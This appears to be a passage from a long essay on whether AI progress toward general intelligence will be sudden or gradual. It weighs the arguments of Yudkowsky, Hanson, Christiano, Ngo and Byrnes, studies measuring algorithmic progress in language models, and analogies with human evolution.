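Chess ability varies widely among people whose brains are much the same size and use much the same energy. An ordinary club player has a rating of about 1200, and a world champion about 2800. By the standard rating formula, the club player would score about one point in 10,000 games against the champion. In a 2025 podcast with Barnett, Erdil estimated that taking chess programs from the club player's level to the champion's required something like a 100,000-fold combined improvement in computing power and software. Both were then researchers at Epoch AI.

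Erdil argues that evolution left large differences in people's chess ability because it did not select for chess. He would not expect anything like a 100,000-fold gap in how much food people need. The comparison is weaker evidence about a general AI, since a chess program has no general ability to improve. But it shows that a small difference between two human brains can correspond to a very long period of engineering work.

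In 2025 Yudkowsky conceded part of the point. After someone wrote on X that the tiny gap in the diagram was completely wrong, he replied that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". He then confirmed to another reader that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to go from apparently the level of a village idiot to apparently the level of Einstein.

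He said his admission did not concern the vast space above Einstein, which was the main subject of the original essay. He added that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024, and that the period in question was less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. He had also won one of the few clear bets his peers had made against him on the matter.

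The concession removes one reason for expecting a jump. If AI had crossed the human range in a few days, nobody would have had time to use the systems in between, but companies have sold them to hundreds of millions of people. The crossing has been slow compared with the fast takeoff Yudkowsky described in 2008, which would take weeks or hours rather than years or decades, but it has been fast by most other standards. AI has now solved open problems that had defeated the best mathematicians, so if it reached the village idiot's level in 2024, it crossed most of the human range in mathematics in about two years.

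One can also accept the concession and keep the original picture. Language models learn from human text, so they may have risen quickly to roughly human level and then slowed down because text by much cleverer authors is scarce. They may also make up for mediocre reasoning with enormous knowledge. In either case, their progress might be weak evidence about an AI with a real core. This explanation is reasonable, but it comes after the event, and it means that nothing today's systems do can count for or against the diagram. In 2023 Yudkowsky said that GPT-4 was staying in a "weird, near-human space" for longer than he had imagined, but that this had changed his model of intelligence "very little."

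### Very good at some things and bad at others

Scott Alexander once described a hard takeoff in which an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but it has not built anything around the sun. Some of its abilities have developed years before others.

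By early 2025, AI models' abilities were already strikingly uneven. Erdil and Barnett noted that within about five years, models had gone from worse than almost any human programmer to among the best in the world at competitive programming. Yet Claude, Anthropic's AI model, took about 72 hours to get out of a cave in a Pokémon game, even though it had read so many guides to the game that it could probably have told a human player what to do. Barnett similarly found that Operator, an OpenAI system that uses a web browser, went in circles on pages that he thought a language model could have explained how to navigate.

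Hanson's view easily explains this. If mathematics and finding the way out of a cave need different skills, we shouldn't expect an AI to acquire them together. It will improve first where developers have plenty of data and an easy way to check the results. If Hanson is right, each remaining weakness will need separate work, and progress will continue to be piecemeal.

Yudkowsky's picture can account for it too. In 2021, well before these examples, he wrote that GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play many games, had a "weirdly shallow kind of generality". Yudkowsky and Christiano record that he thought both were better than chimpanzees at a wide range of problems, but less intelligent and less deeply general. Their training method let them memorise shallow patterns from far more data than any animal could take in. A system like this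 might know every step of the route out of a cave and still be bad at following it. Yudkowsky could take that as a sign that the system lacked the core, rather than as evidence that no core exists.

Both pictures predict an uneven AI at this stage, so the unevenness is poor evidence for either one. How useful the uneven systems have become should count for more. According to Premise 2, an AI without the core would have little effect on the world, and this now looks wrong unless today's models already have some of the core. Yudkowsky said in 2023 that he had found it easier to picture an AI with every capability than one with only some of them, and that this was probably a predictable mistake.

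An AI's abilities also look uneven only by comparison with those of humans, which have odd gaps too. *My Childhood Role Model* points out that a person needs full concentration, with trillions of synapses firing, to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper, while a pocket calculator does it instantly. Erdil and Barnett explain such contrasts with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines are often bad at what people find easy and good at what people find hard. Nearly everyone can assemble flat-pack furniture, probably because the human ability to handle objects evolved over a very long time, but few people can prove a theorem. An AI whose abilities developed differently could therefore be about as general as a human and still seem very strange by comparison.

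The two sides should disagree more clearly about how AI will improve at the things it still does badly. If abilities are separate, an AI that learns to plan a software project will still have to learn to run an office. If they share a core, improvement in one should eventually bring improvement in the other without extra training. AI agents have improved a lot since early 2025, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, without suddenly becoming superhuman at everything. But companies have trained them heavily on software, so their success there is little evidence of how far the ability carries over to other work.

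### Generality in degrees

Much of this evidence fits an intermediate view better than either extreme. On this view, learning one thing helps with others, but only to some extent. Suppose an AI works in 100 fields, and training it in one field raises its score there by 1 point and its score in each of the other 99 by between 0 and 1 point. If the other scores don't rise at all, the total gain is 1 point, which is Hanson's picture in its purest form. If they each rise by a full point, the total gain is 100 points, and the AI has something like a perfect core.

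Even at a fraction of 0.02, about two-thirds of the total gain of 2.98 points comes from fields in which the AI had no training. Someone who tested only one of those fields would hardly notice the improvement. At 0.2, the same training produces a total gain of 20.8 points, about seven times as much. A rise from 0.02 to 0.2 over ten years would make AI improve faster and faster without any sharp break, while the same rise during a single training run would produce a jump.

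Believing that generality comes in degrees doesn't settle whether takeoff will be continuous. That depends on how quickly generality increases and whether useful products appear while it is still low. Yudkowsky allows that AI might become general by degrees. Yudkowsky and Christiano record his view that gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network by many small corrections, leads somewhat more in that direction than evolution did, at least for systems like GPT-3.

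But Yudkowsky also thinks Christiano presents a very specific forecast as the natural default. For the world economy to double in four years before anything more abrupt happens, partly general systems must get past regulators and reluctant customers and spread through most industries, and nobody can find the core in the meantime.

AI sales give some idea of the spread of partly general systems. Erdil and Barnett report that in late 2023 Erdil expected the leading AI companies to take about ten years to reach annual revenues of $30 billion to $100 billion. Their faster growth changed his mind more than any result in mathematics did. OpenAI alone had annualized revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026). That is far more than premise 2 would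 suggest for systems without a core, but still less than 0.05 percent of world output.

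## A few deep insights or many small improvements

How quickly AI becomes more general depends partly on how its makers find better methods. Companies take months or years to buy chips and build data centres, mostly in public view, but a researcher can think of a better method overnight and keep it secret. *Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that produces a more capable model from the same computing power. Researchers usually express it as a multiple, so a twofold gain means reaching the same result with half the computing power.

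Whether one team could leap ahead depends on how large the individual gains are. Suppose the undiscovered ideas would together make training 1,000 times as efficient. There could be three ideas that each multiply efficiency by ten, or 73 that each raise it by 10 percent. Two rival teams work in secret for a year, and each has an even chance of finding any given idea. With three large ideas, there is a 69 percent chance that one team ends the year at least ten times as efficient as the other, and a 22 percent chance that it is at least a hundred times as efficient. With 73 small ones, luck mostly averages out, so the leader will usually be less than twice as efficient as its rival, and the chance of a tenfold lead is below one in 10,000.

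Publishing ideas would shrink the lead whether the ideas are large or small, because an idea everyone has read about gives nobody an advantage. But large ideas would still cause jumps in the progress of the whole field, while small ones would produce a nearly smooth curve.

### The case for many small ideas

Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when it arrives in a few large pieces, and he has doubted since at least 1998 that AI progress is lumpy. In the mailing-list message *Re: Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1998) quotes a test that Hanson proposed. If most progress in AI came from half a dozen big insights, somebody could write them on one short page, and anyone who understood it would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since this was very far from true, Hanson concluded that AI depends on many small insights that take years to accumulate.

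The test does not separate the value of an idea from the skill needed to use it. One page can describe the main idea behind today's language models, but someone who had read only that page could not train one. An insight may account for most of the gain even if people need years of experience to get any benefit from it.

Hanson's broader evidence comes from research on innovation in general. He told AI Impacts in an interview that most innovation consists of many small advances, with occasional bigger ones, and that academic progress isn't lumpy in any field when measured by citations per paper. *How Lumpy AI Services?* (Hanson 2019) argues from this evidence that a sudden takeoff centred on one small system is unlikely.

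Citations are a doubtful measure of the size of an idea. Researchers tend to cite papers that others already cite, which could produce a similar pattern in every field regardless of the ideas' value. Companies' secret methods get no citations. The general research on innovation is better evidence, but Hanson allows for exceptions such as nuclear weapons and the origin of humans, and Yudkowsky thinks AI will be another.

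### The case for rare large ones

*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) defines an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a wide range of problems easier to solve. Yudkowsky's example is Newton's calculus, a "master key" to a huge set of problems. By contrast, he imagines creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to a number, and later the ability to add 6 to odd numbers. They never evolve general addition, because their special tricks cover nearly everything they need. Yudkowsky thinks evolution mostly works like this, while human researchers can find the general rule. He concludes that programmers with insights into intelligence might gain "discontinuous advantages" over those without them.

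He also described how small ideas could produce a jump through what he calls a cascade, in which each improvement makes another easier to find. For example, farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing. Hanson's evidence concerns the size of individual innovations, so it doesn't rule out a cascade.

Yudkowsky thought he had a real example in 2017, when DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a new version of its Go program. Earlier versions had used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and had learned from games between human experts. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and no human games. It reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself, and was stronger than every earlier version. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that DeepMind had improved the program while discarding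 centuries of Go knowledge, whereas Hanson's view implied that accumulated human knowledge would prevent rapid gains. He argued that Hanson's view also implied that one laboratory would not get far ahead of a market full of specialised suppliers.

Hanson replied that one large advance should hardly change anyone's estimate of how large advances usually are, just as we learn little about earthquakes in general from one big one. Two in a row would have impressed him more. Go is also an unusually favourable case, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, because a program can play against itself as often as it likes. AlphaGo Zero shows that a simple method can replace a great deal of human expertise in one field, but it's weaker evidence that the method came from a single insight, since DeepMind built it partly from ideas that other researchers had already published.

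### The 22,000-fold estimate

A few striking programs can't show how gains are distributed across a whole field. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tried to measure the total. They collected results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared their *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. They started from a formula that earlier researchers had fitted to large models:

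*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of adjustable values (parameters) in the model, and *D* is the amount of training text. *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods have the same effect as increasing *N* and *D* by a fixed percentage each year, and estimated the percentage that best fitted the results.

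Ho and colleagues found that the computing power needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Extended from 2014 to 2023, that rate gives a gain of about 22,000-fold, though they called this a naive extrapolation and did not directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. Physical computing power grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it contributed more.

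The steady halving every eight months is weaker evidence for Hanson than it sounds, because Ho and colleagues assumed a fixed yearly percentage. When they let the rate change once, at the start of a chosen year, they found a pronounced difference only for 2017. They didn't consider this strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and they warned that their method can't give reliable results for short periods or single innovations.

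In 2017 Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the type of neural network that nearly all language models now use. The usual choice before then was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which reads a text one word at a time and updates a running memory. A Transformer instead looks at all the words in a passage together and learns which are relevant to which others. Ho and colleagues estimated that the switch improved models about as much as a sevenfold increase in computing power would have, or nearly two years of average progress, but their range was 3-fold to 46-fold.

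### Looking for the 22,000 in the laboratory

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the gain by experiment. They trained small Transformers with improvements removed one at a time and measured how much more computing power the models needed to do equally well. At this scale, all the improvements they tested came to less than tenfold combined. They then included estimates from other research for better training data (about threefold), better ways of splitting text into pieces (1.6-fold), and mixture-of-experts (twofold), a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. This brought the total to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of about 290 unaccounted for.

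Small improvements also produced a smaller gain together than their separate gains implied. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes one comparison from these experiments. The changes that separate a 2017-style Transformer from a modern one would have produced a 3.5-fold gain together if each had kept its separate value, but they produced only a 1.3-fold gain. A company could therefore run many successful experiments and get much less from them than it expected.

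Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a series of sizes. The avoidable part of the loss fell as a power of the compute used, and it fell faster for Transformers. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for 2017-style Transformers and 0.093 for modern ones. The Transformer is therefore a *scale-dependent improvement*, meaning its advantage over LSTMs grows with compute.

A small difference between two methods' exponents can produce a large difference in efficiency as computing power grows. Suppose the avoidable loss falls as *C*^−*a* with an old method and as *C*^−1.2*a* with a new one, where *C* is computing power. To match the new method at computing power *C*, the old method needs an amount proportional to *C*^1.2, so the new method's advantage grows as *C*^0.2. A thousand-fold rise in computing power would multiply that advantage by 1,000^0.2, or about four, turning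 a twofold advantage into an eightfold one without any improvement to the method. The exponents for LSTMs and 2017-style Transformers differ by a factor of about 1.33, so the same rise would multiply the Transformer's advantage by nearly ten.

The other scale-dependent improvement corrected how developers divide computing power between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended spending most of any increase in computing power on a larger model. In 2022 the DeepMind team behind the Chinchilla model showed that the amount of text should grow about as fast as the model.

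Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 levels of computing power, the Transformer provided a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold, and the improvements whose value doesn't depend on scale 2.6-fold. These multiply to about 3,360-fold. They lowered the total from 6,930-fold in a 2026 revision, though the original figure still appears in their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally, the Transformer supplied 72 percent of the lower total. Together with the Chinchilla correction, whose value also depends on scale, it supplied 88 percent.

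### A large idea with a gradual benefit

This result partly supports both sides. One design change produced most of the measured progress, while dozens of refinements produced relatively little, as Yudkowsky might have expected. Gundlach and colleagues describe algorithmic progress as more "punctuated" than smooth exponential trends suggest. But much of the benefit came later, as developers spent more on training. According to Forethought, the estimated gain from the Transformer is about 6-fold for a training run of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, 28-fold at 10¹⁷, and 91-fold at the scale of the first Transformers in 2017. It had reached 352-fold by 2023, when the design was already public.

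The arrival of the Transformer wasn't perfectly smooth either. If the 91-fold estimate is right, the new design immediately delivered more than four years' progress at the rate Ho and colleagues found. But giving an LSTM 91 times as much computing power lowers its avoidable loss by only about a quarter. A large saving in computing power can therefore correspond to a modest improvement in performance, so here too, whether 2017 counts as a jump depends on the measure.

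Scale-dependent improvements could also produce a jump if researchers discovered them late. Suppose a future method improves on the Transformer by the same ratio of 1.2 between exponents, and the two are equally good at 10²⁰ operations. If researchers find the new method when the largest training runs use 10²¹ operations, it offers a 1.6-fold gain, which they could easily miss. If they don't find it until the largest runs use 10²⁷, it offers a 25-fold gain at once.

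Forethought thinks such long delays are unlikely, because large-scale experiments make good methods more obvious. Even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM today, so somebody would have noticed by now. This supports the view that progress will be continuous, provided that many developers can afford the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. Only the few companies with the most computing power could discover such a method, and they might not publish it.

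The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose a company trains ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers and changes nothing else. Its methods appear to improve by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays exactly twofold. A forecaster who sees the first figure could think that researchers keep making discoveries when they have made none.

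### How firm the new estimate is

The 3,360-fold total depends on extrapolating far beyond the scaling experiments. The largest Transformer in them had about 29 million parameters, and a typical leading model of 2023 took tens of thousands of times as much computing power to train. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the exponents 25 percent smaller or larger, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves fixed to a measured result at 10¹⁶ operations. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction still accounted for most of the gain in every variation, so the conclusion that a few ideas dominated is more robust than the total.

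That conclusion could still be wrong if LSTMs can scale better than they did in the experiments. Researchers spent years learning how to train large Transformers, and nobody has put the same effort into large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings might narrow the gap or even change the exponents.

The two figures also cover different periods. Ho and colleagues gave the 22,000-fold figure for 2014 to 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues compare it with their own total for 2012 to 2023. If the computing power needed had halved every eight months for those eleven years, the gain would have been over 90,000-fold, so the experiments may explain less of the trend than the comparison suggests.

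Forethought's main criticism would strengthen the case for scale-dependent improvements. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two other analyses in which its advantage grows with scale. The gain is 7-fold at 10²² operations in one analysis and 20-fold at only 10²⁰ in the other. The estimates differ widely, but both are well above twofold.

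### Byrnes on progress since 2018

Steven Byrnes, who expects a sudden takeoff from a new kind of AI, has used these results to work out what researchers actually improved. In Byrnes (2026), *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he divides progress since 2018 into five kinds:

| Kind of progress | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning method | Mixture-of-experts, better network components | Probably under 10-fold, apart from the Transformer and the right settings for it |
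| Handling long texts | Forms of attention that need less memory | Probably very important, but he gives no figure |
| Tuning for particular hardware | Faster code, less precise arithmetic | Perhaps 20-fold over a careless first version, with a firm ceiling |
| Training data | Work by paid experts, text from larger models | Important, but he gives no overall figure |
| New abilities | Learning from human feedback, reasoning, images, tools | Impossible to express as a saving in computing power |

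A tenfold gain over about eight years is roughly 30 percent a year, far below the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. Byrnes first guessed three- to fivefold and raised the figure after readers objected. He relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, so his estimate isn't independent evidence for their findings, and he says he has no experience of training language models.

Byrnes checks his account against the falling cost of training a model like GPT-2. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training the original in 2019. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has since released nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about $73 to train. The cost has therefore fallen 600-fold in seven years, halving every nine months. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, tuning for 2.5 and better data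 for 8. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to show that his account was possible, so they aren't measurements.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a much higher estimate in 2025, guessing that improvements added up to about fourfold a year. He wrote that leading companies regularly find small improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes find twofold ones, and very occasionally find tenfold ones. It takes nearly thirteen of the small improvements, compounded, to equal one tenfold improvement, so even in Amodei's description the rare large ideas could matter a great deal.

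Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some progress twice. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, and finds that the larger system uses only 40 percent. Its engineers then raise that back to 60 percent. They might call this a 1.5-fold improvement in methods, but an outsider who already counts all the new chips as extra computing power should not count it again. Byrnes admits that Amodei knows far more than he does about what happens inside a leading company, and Amodei may be including discoveries that outsiders haven't seen.

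Byrnes cares about the question because of what it implies for a new kind of AI. Researchers might soon get close to the best efficiency that a given approach allows, or each approach might leave room for thousands of person-years of improvements, worth many factors of ten in total. Byrnes believes the first, which he loosely associates with Christiano, and thinks the history of language models favours it.

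The two men draw opposite conclusions from this shared belief. Christiano thinks that because developers quickly use up the easy gains, none are left for a single project to collect all at once. Byrnes thinks that if somebody discovers a new approach that can lead to AGI, researchers will bring it close to its full power very quickly, so there won't be years of weak versions. His conclusion depends on the new approach needing little training data and computing power, as he expects. Language models needed enormous amounts of both, and were weak but increasingly useful for years while developers supplied more data and computing power. Byrnes doesn't think the comparison is very strong evidence.

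### Progress on a fixed stock of chips

If better methods mostly pay off as computing power grows, progress should slow when that growth stops. Forethought estimates from the experiments that, with the actual growth in computing power, better methods raised efficiency about 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025. If every training run had been held at 10¹⁸ operations, the same methods would have raised it 155-fold, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7.

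Even the 155-fold gain came mostly from the Transformer. The exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured imply that switching from LSTMs to Transformers gave about a 60-fold gain at that scale, which leaves only a two- or threefold gain from everything else in eight years. That record gives little support to the idea of a software-only intelligence explosion, in which automated researchers improve AI faster and faster without more chips.

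But Forethought argues that the same evidence could make such an explosion more likely. If larger computers make new kinds of improvement possible, past progress is a poor guide to what researchers could find with today's machines, let alone those of 2035. There may be many ideas that work only at 10²⁷ operations and that nobody has had time to look for. Someone who already expects the future to resemble the past will lower their estimate of progress on fixed hardware, but a skeptic can take the same evidence as another reason not to extrapolate from the past.

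### Data, post-training and unpublished work

The largest gaps in these measurements are in areas where companies now spend a great deal of effort, including training data. Ho and colleagues couldn't tell whether a model learned more from the same text or had better text. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, but they cite one study that found a tenfold gain from a carefully selected dataset, although most older web datasets were within about threefold of each other. Improvements in data could support Hanson's view, since hiring experts and filtering text sound like many separate small jobs. They could also include a large idea, such as a much better way for one model to write training material for another.

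Both studies also exclude *post-training*, the further training that teaches a text-predicting model to follow instructions or solve problems. Its most important recent result is the reasoning model, which learns by working through problems whose answers a computer can check. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in the computing power used for the original training. Forethought thinks it was probably the largest single improvement in AI performance of the last few years. It also suspects that the technique is scale-dependent, because a model must sometimes succeed before training can reinforce its successes. Nobody has measured this as cleanly as the change from LSTMs to Transformers. If Forethought is right, reasoning would be another large idea within a decade of the Transformer, which would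 be hard to reconcile with the theory that small ideas account for nearly all the gains.

Gundlach and colleagues' totals leave out innovations made after 2023. Companies may also have important methods they have never published.

Secret methods should still make one company's models better than others trained with the same computing power. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) looked for this advantage in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It compared their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and separated the effects of computing power, methods shared across the field, and the company that made each model.

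Microsoft used computing power about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek about twice as efficiently. But this advantage mattered mainly for smaller models. The best model at the end of the period used nearly 5,000 times as much computing power as the best at the start, while shared methods improved 7.5-fold. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of the leading models' performance to computing power, and conclude that a company is unlikely to stay ahead unless it has more computing power than its rivals.

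These results are evidence against a small team with ordinary hardware taking the lead in language models by cleverness alone. They are weaker evidence against a company that already has the most computing power pulling further ahead through a large discovery. Mertens and colleagues estimate one average advantage for each company over the whole period, so a sudden discovery would appear only as an unusually good model. That would be hard to distinguish from the usual variation, because models from the same company already differed enormously. Even after allowing for release date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. If a company had found the successor to the Transformer but had not yet released a model that used it, the discovery would not appear in the data.

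## Evolution or ordinary technology as the precedent

Nobody has seen AGI arrive before, and outsiders can't see what companies have discovered in secret, so forecasters look to similar events in the past. Christiano compares AI with ordinary technology, which many firms improve a little at a time. Yudkowsky compares it with human evolution, in which one line of apes came to dominate the planet.

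### One event, many classes

A *reference class* is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a particular 60-year-old man will live to 85. He smokes and runs marathons. Suppose 45 percent of all men his age live that long, compared with 25 percent of smokers and 65 percent of marathon runners. The insurer could look up smokers who run marathons, but might find only four, and adding the man's job and home town would leave only him. He belongs to all these classes, and the records don't show which one the insurer should use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

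Many philosophers think the reference class problem affects only frequentism, the view that a probability is how often something happens in a class of cases. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of it also affect the main rival views, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. A forecaster who calls a figure "just my own estimate" still has to decide which past cases to base it on.

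AGI would be both a new technology and a new kind of mind. The history of technology suggests a gradual takeoff, since AI Impacts found that large, robust jumps were uncommon, even in a sample that favoured them. The main precedent for a new kind of mind, human evolution, suggests an abrupt one. It is a single event, so it can't supply a base rate, but it may be the only precedent that resembles AGI in the way that matters.

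### From chimpanzees to humans

The evolutionary argument starts from the fact that human brains are roughly three times the size of other great apes' brains but have much the same structure. Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor some 6 million years ago, which is only about 1 percent of the history of animals. Natural selection takes many generations to spread each genetic change through a population, so Yudkowsky infers that it can't have added very many in that time. Yet humans have built nuclear reactors and walked on the moon, while chimpanzees fish for insects with sticks. If all this is right, a modest change in the design of a mind can vastly change its effect on the world, and an AI developer might stumble on such a change too.

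In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky also points out that brains selected for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans turned out to be capable of designing a nuclear plant. No animal evolved separately for metallurgy and nuclear physics. Yudkowsky explains this with the general-core thesis.

By the standards of AI, tripling the size of a brain is a small step. The computing power behind leading language models grew about a million-fold from 2014 to 2023, which means it tripled about twelve times, or once every nine months or so. No single tripling produced a change as large as the one from ape to human over the last 6 million years. But Yudkowsky wouldn't expect size alone to be enough. In *New report*, the post that announced his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he wrote that most of the difference between modern humans and *Australopithecus*,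 an early relative with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's, probably came from better "software".

The comparison also leaves out the intermediate species, such as *Homo erectus*. They are extinct, so the gap between the surviving species looks wider than any single step that evolution took. Yudkowsky accepts that *Homo erectus* was "a slightly worse human" that came first. But for most of its existence it had little more than stone tools, so the intermediate species are better evidence for gradual change in brains than in power.

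Ngo uses the same premises to argue against part of Yudkowsky's view. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he expects Yudkowsky to claim that a system which memorises patterns must go through a sharp change in its basic algorithms before it can reason reliably about unfamiliar problems. Ngo thinks humans probably went through no such change, because their brains are so similar to chimpanzees' and the two lines separated so recently. If he is right, AI may not need a fundamentally new method to become general. Its abilities could still jump, because according to the evolutionary argument a small change can have a huge effect.

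### What natural selection rewarded

Christiano accepts that humans became powerful very quickly but thinks the reason doesn't apply to AI. In a passage that Ngo quotes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Christiano argues that natural selection was not favouring chimpanzees for inventing technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so there may have been simple changes still available that would have made them much better at all three.

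Christiano suggests two reasons for this neglect. Natural selection doesn't favor a skill just because it will matter to an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who barely benefit from passing on knowledge, even though their group may benefit enormously. Evolution therefore makes steady progress on whatever it is selecting for, while other abilities can change very fast. AI developers want useful systems at every stage, so Christiano expects usefulness to improve steadily. His explanation fits AI Impacts' finding that jumps were most common in features that weren't the main aim of the work.

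In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a reader called Rohin gives the example of a physics student who has never studied abstract algebra. He needs it for research on general relativity, and learns it quickly because physics has already taught him a lot of mathematics. A graph of his ability in algebra would show a sudden jump, but a graph of his ability in physics would not. The jump appears because he hadn't been trying to learn algebra before, not because he had studied badly.

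Christiano also argues that his explanation limits how much anyone can learn from the human case. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that intelligence naturally improves in jumps, and that if it does, a leap like the human one was certain. If it doesn't, Christiano's explanation could still have produced the leap. If the chance of that was 50 percent, the leap should raise the person's 20 percent only to 33 percent, but if it was 5 percent, the leap should raise it to 83 percent. Yudkowsky replies that theories that explain away the few awkward cases often aren't very probable to begin with.

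His larger objection is that selection pressures can't change what is possible. If a fairly small number of genes gave an ape so many new abilities, then some small change to a mind can do that, whatever evolution was selecting for. He concedes that general ability should develop somewhat differently when developers are aiming for it. But he complains that Christiano shows only that AI might develop differently from humans, and then goes back to assuming smooth progress without working out what the new curve would look like.

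Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree less about when general ability will first appear. Christiano expects developers to reach it early, in a weak form, by accepting a system that is slow or expensive. Yudkowsky finds it "very plausibly true" that the first general AI will be simpler than a chimpanzee's brain. He doesn't think this guarantees years of weak but useful systems, because developers could respond to an exciting result with a hundred times as much computing power. The AI might also already be able to write code and do exact arithmetic, which early humans could not.

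### Ngo's two questions

In his essay, Ngo tests Christiano's reply by asking whether some simple change would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. He estimates about a 50 percent chance that the answer to the first question is yes and a 30 percent chance for the second, and describes both numbers as very rough.

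Chimpanzees have fairly good memories and social skills, but they lack anything like human language or teaching. Parrots can pronounce words, yet they haven't developed even a simple language. Ngo considers three explanations for why other animals lack advanced cultural skills:

- **Culture isn't much use until an animal's other abilities are nearly human (40 percent).** A skill passes along a chain of learners until somebody copies it wrongly. If each learner copies it correctly 90 percent of the time, the chain averages about ten learners. At 95 percent it averages twenty, and at 99 percent a hundred. A modest improvement in copying could therefore make culture much more valuable.
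- **Culture would be useful, but selection doesn't favour it (45 percent).** Language needs both a speaker and a listener, and a listener has to worry about lies. This is the explanation that best fits Christiano's reply. Ngo has some doubts about it, because animals have evolved other kinds of cooperation despite similar problems, often by starting among relatives.
- **The skills are too complex for animals without other advanced abilities (15 percent).** Human infants learn language with remarkable ease, which may depend on abilities that evolved earlier.

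The first and third explanations, with a combined 55 percent, suggest that a new ability can become useful or attainable rather suddenly once others exist, even if developers aim for it all along. A commenter pointed out that the copying argument is weaker if some skills are easier to copy than others, because the number of skills a species can pass on might then grow gradually even if each has its own sharp threshold. Ngo thought this was a good point, but said accurate copying probably matters more when one skill depends on another.

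On the second question, Ngo argues that researchers can miss simple ideas for a long time. Many dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of early networks. He also suspects that people who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees.

AI developers also have less direct control over their products than most engineers do. They choose the training method and the data, but training determines the details of the network, and they may be unable to specify the abilities they want. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text and found that it could do many other things. Ngo thinks developers might similarly build AGI by training on whatever tasks are easiest to measure and hoping the skills carry over. Some of the most important abilities would then be side effects, as they were in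 evolution.

Developers have since moved closer to the process Christiano described. They train reasoning models directly on the problems they want solved, and improve coding agents because customers pay for them. His reply is therefore fairly convincing for programming and mathematics, but less so for abilities that are hard to grade, such as judging which research is worth doing, because these still depend partly on skills carrying over from other training.

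Christiano answers that such surprises may happen in individual training runs but don't happen to the field as a whole. Rohin adds that the target matters more than the skill of whoever is pursuing it. Even if AI developers were as poor at planning as evolution, he would expect continuous progress as long as they kept judging systems by their usefulness.

Another commenter calculated that if Christiano's reply requires a yes to both questions, Ngo should think it has only a 15 percent chance of being right. But Ngo had moved only slightly towards a very fast takeoff, and said that after so many steps he was losing confidence that the discussion was about the right thing. Rohin thought a yes to the first question would actually support fast takeoff, because if a simple change could transform a chimpanzee, one might also transform a neural network. It is hard to give the chimpanzee evidence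 much weight when careful readers disagree about which side it supports.

### Children, chimpanzees and orangutans

So far both sides have mostly assumed that humans are powerful because individual humans are clever. The Harvard evolutionary biologist Joseph Henrich and his coauthor Muthukrishna argue in *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023) that human achievements instead come mainly from sharing information within communities and across generations. They note that several people independently invented calculus, the telephone and the theory of natural selection, which suggests that the necessary ideas were already circulating.

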